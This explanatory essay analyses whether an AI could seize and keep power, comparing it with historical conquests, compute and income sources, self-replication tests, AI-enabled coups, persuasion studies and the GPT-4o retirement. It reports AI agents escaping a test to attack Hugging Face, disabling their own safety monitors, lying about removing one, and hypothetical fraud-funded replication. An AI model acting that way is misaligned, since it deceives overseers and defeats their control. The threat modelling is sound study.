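Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that European diseases were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded, and that the better lesson for AI concerned pandemics. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He also argued that even if disease had cut the Native Americans' strength by 90 per cent, the conquerors would still have beaten an empire 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett thought this understated the damage, because a society that loses nine in ten of its people also loses its chain of command, which reduces its power by much more than 90 per cent.

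Kokotajlo added a caveat to his post that limited the claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books, one of them a nineteenth-century account of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. The timing of the epidemics supports that decision better for Mexico than for Peru, where disease had helped to start a civil war before Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, disease did more to preserve Spanish rule than to establish it. This matters a great deal for lock-in, though little for Kokotajlo's question about takeover.

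A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk suggested that for about a generation a newly conquered region uses up at least as many resources as it provides, because the conqueror has to garrison it and cannot easily turn its people into soldiers. If so, an invader who kept expanding would get weaker. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés sent his local allies on new expeditions soon after Tenochtitlan fell, and that Albuquerque used local men to police and garrison the ports he took. He added that large empires would never have formed if territory usually used up more resources than it provided.

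The commenter then asked why no empire had conquered the whole world. Kokotajlo replied that larger empires have slower communications and less cohesion. Another participant had noticed that large premodern empires seemed to stop at about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire split within a generation of passing that size. This can't have been a firm limit, because Qing China governed about 300 million people by 1800. Conquest was also profitable in some places, such as Bengal, but not in others, such as southern Chile.

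Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of choosing cases that suited his argument. He answered that three men from one corner of Europe had made huge conquests within a few decades, which was unlikely to be luck. After reading about Cortés and Pizarro, he had also predicted he would find a similar conqueror from the same period, and he found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching. This is a weak test, because someone who searches for a successful conqueror can find one no matter how many others failed.

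When a listener asked about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. Barreto's expedition on the Zambezi and the Spanish campaign in southern Chile also failed, but such failures don't refute the claim that small forces occasionally win.

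### No homeland, but many copies

Cortés's opponents could kill his men but could not attack Spain, and ships kept bringing more soldiers and horses. An AI would start on a company's computers, running on electricity that other people supply. The company could disconnect the computers or delete the AI, and a government could order it to do so. The AI would have no distant homeland to send help. In the model, the people who make up *D* would initially hold most of the AI's local strength *H*.

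However, an AI could create a second base by copying its weights to other machines. Spain needed about twenty years to raise a soldier and months to ship him to Peru, while a copy of an AI would already have all the training of the original. Access to compute would still limit how many copies could run at once. Copies could also share a weakness, so a defender's method for detecting or disabling one might work on all of them.

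Kokotajlo expects AI systems to coordinate well, and he notes that the conquistadors won even while fighting each other. Identical copies of an AI system might avoid a civil war like the one Pizarro's followers fought, since no copy would have its own estate or family to favour. But copies with different instructions or information could still disagree.

An AI might also work much faster than people. If it did a year's planning in a week, it could study a government, write thousands of messages and revise its plans before a committee had met twice. It would still have to wait for builders to finish a power station or for officials to decide whom to obey.

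### How long do AI leads last?

The research group Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into an index of general capability. In its 2026 table of models, the lead on that index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind closed ones.

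The invaders had far longer to consolidate. The table below shows how many times faster an AI would have to be to finish within each lead, based on the consolidation periods from the earlier comparison of seven cases.

| Case | Consolidation | To finish in seven weeks | To finish in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 7 years | 52 times faster | 21 times faster |
| Diu | 11 years | 82 times faster | 33 times faster |
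| Mexico | 22 years | 163 times faster | 66 times faster |
| New Zealand | 32 years | 238 times faster | 96 times faster |
| Peru | 40 years | 297 times faster | 120 times faster |

Fast thinking alone might not be enough. Suppose consolidation takes people 84 months, with 80 months of planning, negotiation and paperwork that an AI could speed up, and four months of construction that it could not. An AI working at 100 times human speed would cut the 80 months to 0.8 and finish in 4.8 months. Even a faster AI would need at least four months because of the construction.

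The index is also a poor measure of military edge. A model can take first place by a fraction of a point, which would give it no useful advantage in a conflict. It could also lead by a wide margin on mathematics and programming without being better at winning allies or controlling territory.

But gaps between released models may understate a company's real lead. Companies usually test a finished model for months before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its documentation, and released it in March 2023. A company might also keep its best model for its own research. Epoch's table would then show the company falling behind while it was actually pulling ahead.

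Suppose company A releases a model in May and company B releases an equally good one in June. The public gap is one month. If A finished its model six months before release and B finished two months before, A had its model in November and B in April, so A's real lead was five months. If the delays were reversed, B was three months ahead. Outsiders cannot work out the real lead unless they know what each company has not released.

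Kokotajlo and his co-authors now want governments to reduce this uncertainty. Their policy roadmap, *AI 2040*, recommends ways to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Lawfare, the roadmap describes a scenario in which the United States and China are very open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. This openness would also make it harder for a company or an AI to build a long lead in secret.

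### Could a few months be enough?

A lead of a few months might matter more if technology were changing much faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. Many people inferred from this that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one would be able to, even in such a world.

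He argued that on several occasions since about 1700, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter aircraft could easily beat those of thirty years before. If a thirty-year lead was once enough, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

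He thought a project could plausibly keep such a lead, because spies and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times more effective just because research sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. AI companies could also spend years developing technology without selling it, because investors or a parent company would pay their costs.

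The table converts several leads into the equivalent during the Industrial Revolution.

| Lead | If progress is 10 times faster | If progress is 100 times faster | Speed-up needed to equal 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 years | 13 years | 223 times |
| Four months | 3.3 years | 33 years | 90 times |
| Six months | 5 years | 50 years | 60 times |
| One year | 10 years | 100 years | 30 times |

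Kokotajlo wrote that a six-month lead would be worth 15 to 150 years, but by his own speed-up it would be worth 5 to 50. A seven-week lead would be worth less than thirty years even at the highest speed he considered. His argument therefore holds only if there is a hidden lead longer than the public ones, or if progress is at the faster end of Christiano's range.

Kokotajlo had imagined Germany in 1939 travelling back to 1910 and overpowering everyone. One commenter objected that the German army depended on imports and supply networks that did not exist in 1910. An AI might likewise have a brilliant weapon design but no factory that could build it.

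Rivals could also form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo answered that this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that could gain a decisive strategic advantage. This second reply supports the claim that somebody could dominate, but not that the original leader could.

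By January 2021 Kokotajlo had found a larger mistake himself, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is ten ideas ahead and its rivals discover ten ideas a year, so its lead is one year. If the rivals start discovering 100 ideas a year, they can discover those ten in about five weeks, and the project needs a lead of 100 ideas to stay a year ahead.

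A project that relied only on its own discoveries could keep its lead, measured in time, because its research would speed up along with everyone else's. But if it got 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, its rivals would get them too, and its lead would shrink. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead while research sped up like this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

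A reader then asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. If ten secret ideas are enough to break into every rival's computers, it doesn't matter that the rivals will discover them five weeks later, as long as the leader acts first. Kokotajlo accepted that this might be a better model. He still thought a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

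Christiano had agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo said he was imagining a company that was taken over by its own AI systems and then gained control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some dishonest methods, rather than by going to war with the United States. That would be closer to how the East India Company acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes than to the Portuguese assault on Melaka.

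Nuclear weapons would make an open attack especially risky. Two researchers told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI might improve a country's ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, but that near-certainty of success would remain extremely hard to achieve. This is partly because nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of 400 warheads, 20 would survive. The researchers thought the most plausible way to stop surviving warheads from being used was a cyberattack on the networks between leaders and their weapons. An AI with no cities to protect might be less deterred by retaliation than a government would, though it would still need power stations and data centres. An AI that gained power through a government's own officials would not have to launch a strike.

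Kokotajlo has since focused less on decisive strategic advantage and more on points of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. Such a point could come before an AI controlled much territory, just as the Inca empire might have lost its best chance to expel the Spaniards well before Vilcabamba fell.

### Why control by AI might last longer

An AI that secured control might keep it for much longer than any human government. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this case in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build an institution that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

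Human regimes struggle to keep their goals unchanged because rulers die and their successors want different things. Digital information can survive unchanged if someone stores several copies and regularly corrects any that differ. If each of three copies independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a particular place, a majority will be wrong there only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and more copies would reduce the risk further. An institution could store whole AI systems, compare the ones at work with the originals and replace any whose goals had changed. If a new situation made the goals unclear, the institution could restart an old version and ask what it would have wanted.

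The institution would also need people or machines to carry out its decisions. Many of the conquerors became vulnerable because they relied on people who could withdraw their support, as Creole officers did in Mexico, sepoys in India and voters in France. AI systems could replace soldiers, police and officials. If these systems all shared the institution's goals, it would not have to pay or persuade them, and its subjects could not win them over.

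Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. It would then have no serious rival. An AI with a lead of a few months would first have to reach that position, and they do not show that it could. They also assume that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen set of goals. An AI that had seized power would have to solve a similar problem for its copies and successors.

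Before *AGI and Lock-in* appeared, Holden Karnofsky had used the possibility of lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he admitted that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail. Its claims about storing information rest on well-understood engineering, but its claims about institutions are more speculative because nobody has yet observed AI systems running a government for even ten years.

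## Could an AI system secure its own money and computing power?

An AI system stops when the machines running it stop. To keep control after a brief lead ended, it would need an income it could spend on computing power, much as the East India Company used Bengal's taxes to pay for soldiers. Its opponents would also have to be unable to cut off either the income or the computing power.

### Four ways to get compute

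Developers and customers give an AI computing power whenever they run it. An AI with money could also rent servers from a cloud provider or buy its own, and one that was good at hacking could take over other people's machines.

| Source of compute | Who could cut it off quickly | Who could cut it off more slowly | What might delay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | The owner of the machines, or its cloud provider | The power company | The owner may not notice the misuse, or may lose money by stopping the AI |
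| Rented | The cloud provider, or the bank handling the payments | A court or government | The provider may not know that its customer is an AI |
| Bought outright | The power company | The chip supplier, or a court that seizes the building | The site may have its own generators |
| Taken | The owner, after finding the intruder | The cloud provider or the police | The AI may be running on many machines with different owners |

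The chip supplier would take longest to cut off an AI system's computing power. It usually can't switch off chips it has already sold, but it can refuse to sell more. A data centre without replacements loses capacity as its chips fail, while rivals install better ones.

### How many copies could an income pay for?

The number of copies an AI could keep running equals its yearly income, after other expenses, divided by the yearly cost of running one copy.

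A shop in San Francisco gives a rough idea of what it costs to run an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how well AI models run businesses, opened Andon Market in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) puts the fees for the AI at about $20,000 over roughly five months, or about $48,000 a year.

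| Yearly income left for compute | Copies at $48,000 each |
|---|---|
| $48,000 | 1 |
| $1 million | 21 |
| $100 million | 2,083 |
| $1 billion | 20,833 |

This price covers one agent managing one small shop and includes any profit Anthropic makes. An AI running its own weights on rented chips might pay much less per copy, though harder work might cost more.

Training a new model costs far more than running a copy of an old one. Epoch AI researchers projected in 2024 that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, enough to run almost 21,000 Lunas for a year. An AI that had copied its own weights could keep running on very little money, because it wouldn't have to pay for its training again. But it could not afford to train a successor, and its rivals would go on training theirs. In the model, its multiplier *m* would fall to 1 and then keep falling, because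 the rivals' newer systems would be better than the old copies.

### What AI-run businesses have earned

AI models have made money most easily in simulations. Andon Labs launched a simulated vending-machine business, Vending-Bench, in late 2024, and every model it tested failed. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* recounts that the best model emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. By May 2025 a newer model had beaten the human benchmark. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finishes a simulated year with an average of $15,515. If it earned that much in reality, it could pay for about a third of a Luna.

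Real customers were harder to deal with. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic saw this as an early test of whether AI could acquire and manage economic resources. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

In the second phase, newer models, better tools and stricter procedures had largely eliminated loss-making weeks by December, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also gave it an AI manager, which cut discounts by about 80 per cent but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Claudius and the manager ran on the same underlying model and had many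 of the same blind spots, which is some evidence that an AI could not rely on its own copies to catch its mistakes.

Claudius still could not pay for anything without a person's approval. People also stocked the shelves and rescued it from bad deals. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested one of the machines persuaded the AI to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson was more optimistic. He told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the AI at Anthropic's office. He has an interest in saying so, since his company now offers a platform on which AI agents run businesses. The AI was also selling to Anthropic employees, who are unusually friendly customers.

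Anthropic also tested whether Claude could bargain by letting it buy and sell goods for 69 employees in April 2026. The Claude agents made 186 deals worth about $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and some did much better than others, but the participants could not tell. An AI that bargained slightly better than its rivals might therefore profit for some time before anyone objected.

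Andon Market has to pay rent and wages, and it has lost money. After five months, Luna had about $60,000 left of its $100,000 budget and had made about $20,000 in sales, which would just have covered the AI fees. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* gives the rent as $7,500 a month. It also says the shop was down $62,000 after four months, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports and may have mistaken the money left for the money lost. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. One clerk said he was almost running the shop himself.

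Andon Labs began a broader trial on 30 November 2026. Three models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business, bank accounts, web hosting and 77 hours to make a profit without human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
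| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent so little. It turned away customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor that it could have provided in time. Fable made sales but spent more on advertising than they brought in. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that Fable's funeral-programme business made two sales and lost $503. Those sales brought in $338, so the business must have spent about $841.

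Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, against about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. If it had matched that rate with the same clicks and average sale, its revenue would have risen to about $1,640. It spent about $1,710, so it would still have lost about $14 per business, before counting delivery costs on the extra orders and the cost of running the AI. Fable also had only three days, which is a short time to build a business. Its figures are consistent with Andon Labs' conclusion that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

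METR, a research group that tests AI systems, was more worried about crime than about honest earnings. It had expected that rogue agents might struggle to earn enough money for hardware, but concluded that even fairly weak ones had many ways to do it (METR, 2024). It calculated that capturing 5 per cent of one kind of email fraud would earn them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At Luna's price, $300 million would run 6,250 copies. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying into the thousands or millions.

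But the calculation assumes the 5 per cent share, and human criminals would be competing for it. Banks and police would also look harder for the money as losses grew. Cloud companies and chip makers could check their customers more carefully, which might keep the agents from getting most of the available computing power even if they had the money. So METR's argument is a good reason not to rely on a lack of money to stop a rogue AI, but it does not show that a rogue AI could keep a large income for long.

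### Property in somebody else's name

No major legal system recognises an AI system as a person who can own property, sign a contract or be sued. An AI therefore needs a person or a company to hold any money it earns.

Luna recruited Andon Market's staff, but Andon Labs formally employs them. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs asked Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker should stay, and Luna recommended dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

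The AIs running the 15 businesses had the same difficulty with sign-up forms. Some websites asked for a date of birth, which an AI does not have. Gemini twice made one up, while Fable refused because that would be a false statement about identity. Astra would not agree to websites' terms for its businesses and asked people for help 21 times, according to Faisal. An AI more willing to lie could give false answers on the forms, but a bank that found out could close the account.

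The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American laws a person could set up a limited liability company and then withdraw, leaving software in effective control. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Cryptocurrency offers a partial way around banks, because anyone with the secret key to an account can spend the money in it. But the owner of a building or a power station will usually want a contract as well as payment.

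Using a company also lets an AI's opponents freeze the company's accounts, question its directors or ask a court to dissolve it. The East India Company's right to collect Bengal's taxes also depended on a document, the diwani grant, but the company had an army to defend that revenue.

### Could an AI run copies of itself elsewhere?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures whether a model could make copies of itself that spread across the internet. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments, and AISI judged real-world attempts unlikely to succeed.

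The tests cover separate parts of the task, such as obtaining compute and keeping a copy running. AISI simulated outside services, including payment processors and cloud providers. A model that can't do one of the parts probably can't replicate by itself, but AISI does not claim that a model that can do each part could replicate. In earlier tests, models often failed when a service checked the customer's identity, an obstacle the AI-run businesses also met.

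A model that gets better at each step of replication can become far more likely to complete the whole process, even if most attempts still fail. Suppose replication takes four independent steps. A model that succeeds at each step 5 per cent of the time would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts. At 60 per cent per step, it would complete them in about 13 per cent of attempts. Ten tries would then give it a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless an early failure alerted somebody who stopped the rest.

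The best results in AISI's report come from models tested in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger ones, so 60 per cent is probably too low for the best models of late 2026. AISI's judgement about the real world is equally old, and events in July 2026 gave more reason to doubt it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to isolate them, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and moved to contain them.

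In a report published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

The agents got out of their test environment and into another company's systems. AISI had tested this kind of behavior mostly in simulation. The agents also coordinated in large numbers, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to them, in which time a rogue AI working at many times human speed could do a lot.

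However, the agents never had a secure base. They held nothing after breaking in, just as the Portuguese held nothing after bombarding Calicut in 1500. The agents were running on compute that OpenAI had granted, and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. At Luna's price, an AI would need $57.6 million a year to run 1,200 agents by itself. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scorer worked, so it is poor evidence of how agents would fare if they were trying to get money or a permanent place to run.

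OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

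By early October OpenAI's agents were doing internal coding work, so either the pause had ended or it did not cover that work. Two of these agents weakened the systems OpenAI used to monitor them. On 3 October an agent that had been told not to send messages on the office chat app switched off alerts to the security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 6 October it came to light that another agent had removed the monitor from a program it was moving, then told the programmer that it had not.

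OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It does not know whether the agents took their instructions too far or have a tendency to avoid monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. This is less alarming than a plan to escape, but it could have the same effect on OpenAI, because an owner can only cut off an agent if the owner knows there is a reason to.

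The pauses show that a developer can withdraw compute even when doing so delays its products, but that it may be willing to do so only briefly. By the end of November, Andon Labs was using GPT-6.2 Astra to run businesses.

### Would the income compound?

Revenue from Bengal helped pay for conquests that brought in more revenue. An AI could increase its income in the same way, by paying to run more copies of itself, only if each copy earned more than it cost to run.

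Suppose an AI starts with ten copies, each costing $4,000 a month, and immediately spends any surplus on more copies. The table shows how many copies it would have after seven weeks and after four months. Seven weeks is the median lead between AI models on Epoch's index, and four months is the estimated gap between closed and open models.

| Monthly earnings per copy, after other expenses | Copies after seven weeks | Copies after four months |
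|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 6 | 3 |
| $5,000 | 14 | 24 |
| $8,000 | 31 | 160 |
| $40,000 | About 400 | 100,000 |

At $5,000 a month, the number of copies would double about every three months, whereas the revenue of British India took roughly 25 years to double between 1764 and 1800. Copies need no recruiting or drill, so an AI could reinvest its profits much sooner than the Company could. Even so, it would have only 14 copies after seven weeks. To build a large force within such a short lead, each copy would have to earn several times its cost, and most of the businesses in the published trials with real shops and websites have lost money.

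Each copy would also probably earn less as the copies multiplied, because they would compete for customers with one another and with everyone else using a similar model. Cheaper compute would help the AI's rivals too. The Company had no such competition in Bengal, where nobody could offer the peasants a lower tax and its army could punish anyone else who tried to collect taxes.

The difference in security is probably more important than the difference in profit. In the inequality *m* × *H* > *D*, the Company's revenue added to *H* because its own soldiers held the province, whereas an AI's rented servers add to *H* only until the provider switches them off. Lenders also trusted the Company's revenue, but few people would knowingly lend to an AI whose accounts a court might soon freeze. An AI's income would be much harder to take away if machines could build and power their own data centres,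 or if so many people were running copies of it that nobody could switch them all off.

The East India Company may be a better comparison than small businesses, because it took over Bengal's tax system rather than building one. An AI could similarly gain control of the budget of an established company or government department, which would come with customers, contracts, credit and a legal owner. In Kokotajlo's example, an AI company's own systems take over the company, which would already own or rent some of the world's largest supplies of compute. The AI would then depend on managers to approve payments and engineers to keep the machines running, much as the Company depended on Bengal's landlords and clerks.

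## Would people help an AI system gain and keep control?

An AI system that depended on managers and engineers would need them to keep cooperating. Some people might help it to gain power for themselves. Others might serve it because it paid them or won them over. Officials might come to rely on its advice without thinking of themselves as its helpers. In the model, all these people would add to the AI's local strength, *H*, but they would stop helping for different reasons. A would-be ruler would turn on the AI if it threatened his position, an employee might leave when the pay stopped, and an official might look elsewhere after some bad advice.

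### Seizing power without soldiers

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. De Gaulle went on the radio and told soldiers not to obey them. Many conscripts heard him on transistor radios and refused to cooperate. The generals had some of the army's best regiments on their side, but their coup collapsed within days.

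People who seize power have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. If AI systems could do that work, a small group or a single person might not need anyone else's support, even in an established democracy.

A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could instead build systems that were secretly loyal to him. They would pass the army's security tests and work normally for years before acting on his behalf. If those systems helped to build their successors, they could make them loyal to him too. A few people in a company or government might also keep the most capable model to themselves and use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons until they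 were strong enough to take over.

Suppose a coup needs all ten commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. The coup then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If obedient AI systems replace seven of the commanders, only three people can refuse, and the chance of success rises to 51 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can lead to several more, but that would also happen less often with fewer people in command.

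No one has yet staged such a coup, and the argument depends on armies and governments giving AI systems a lot of authority. Citizens and legislators could see a president replacing his soldiers with machines and try to stop him, but they would have much less warning of a secret loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI companies to check their models for secret loyalties and to share their best systems with several outside groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that no single company's systems control all of it.

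### How a human coup could put an AI in control

In this kind of coup, the AI follows a person's orders, whereas Kokotajlo was writing about an AI that takes power for its own purposes. The two dangers can call for opposite remedies. A model that was more obedient to its owner would be less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to an owner planning a coup. Training the model to refuse unlawful orders would hinder the plotter, but the model would then sometimes have to overrule the people in charge, and it might get the law wrong.

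A human coup could also end with an AI in control. The leader would have to give his AI systems weapons and access to government communications, and few people would be left who could watch or disarm them. If he had plotted in secret, he could not have asked outside experts to test the systems first, so he might discover that they had goals of their own only after dismissing the people who could have stopped them. He could remain head of state and approve whatever the systems proposed, much as the nawabs of Bengal kept their court after the East India Company took their revenue.

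### Can an AI talk people into helping it?

An AI without a powerful patron would have to find its own helpers. It could hire some, as Luna did for its shop, and it might persuade others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations.

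Three of the experiments tested political attitudes. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

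| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not make them reliably more persuasive.

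The AI models won mainly by writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached group, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people were bad at noticing which persuaders gave them false information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also describes experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, and attributes AI's success with voters in them to relevant facts and evidence.

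In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

### Persuasion and loyalty

These effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg's team surveyed the participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When the people in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

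An AI that needed a vote in parliament or a password might not need the effect to last. But to keep power, it would need people to keep helping it while others urged them to stop. The participants had agreed with a policy or given away a few pence. Nobody asked them to obey the persuader, risk their jobs or break the law. They were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and their friends and colleagues might have influenced them more.

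Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a persuasive AI still has to reach people and hold their attention. Its opponents could use AI to argue against it. But an AI could talk to the same person every day for years. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last, though something about long use did make people strongly attached to one model.

### The campaign to save GPT-4o

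GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the list of models users could choose. Users protested within hours. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

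*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from that first protest, which came from only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice. OpenAI may have had other reasons to give in so quickly, such as private complaints or cancelled subscriptions that outsiders could not count.

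GPT-4o stayed available for about six months after its return. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to change how they worked. The company said that newer models now had more of this warmth and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate the model's popularity among people who could choose it if OpenAI also counted people with free accounts, who could not.

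The second protest was larger. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and the number of posts peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. An AI model sorted the posts by theme. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent argued that nothing could replace it. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports a petition with more than 20,000 signatures, threats to cancel subscriptions and letters to investors. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

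Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to OpenAI's models. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*). By then, one supporter was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that people could keep it without the company having to run it. GPT-4o was due to be removed from the API too on 14 January 2027 (Digital Matters, 2026, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*).

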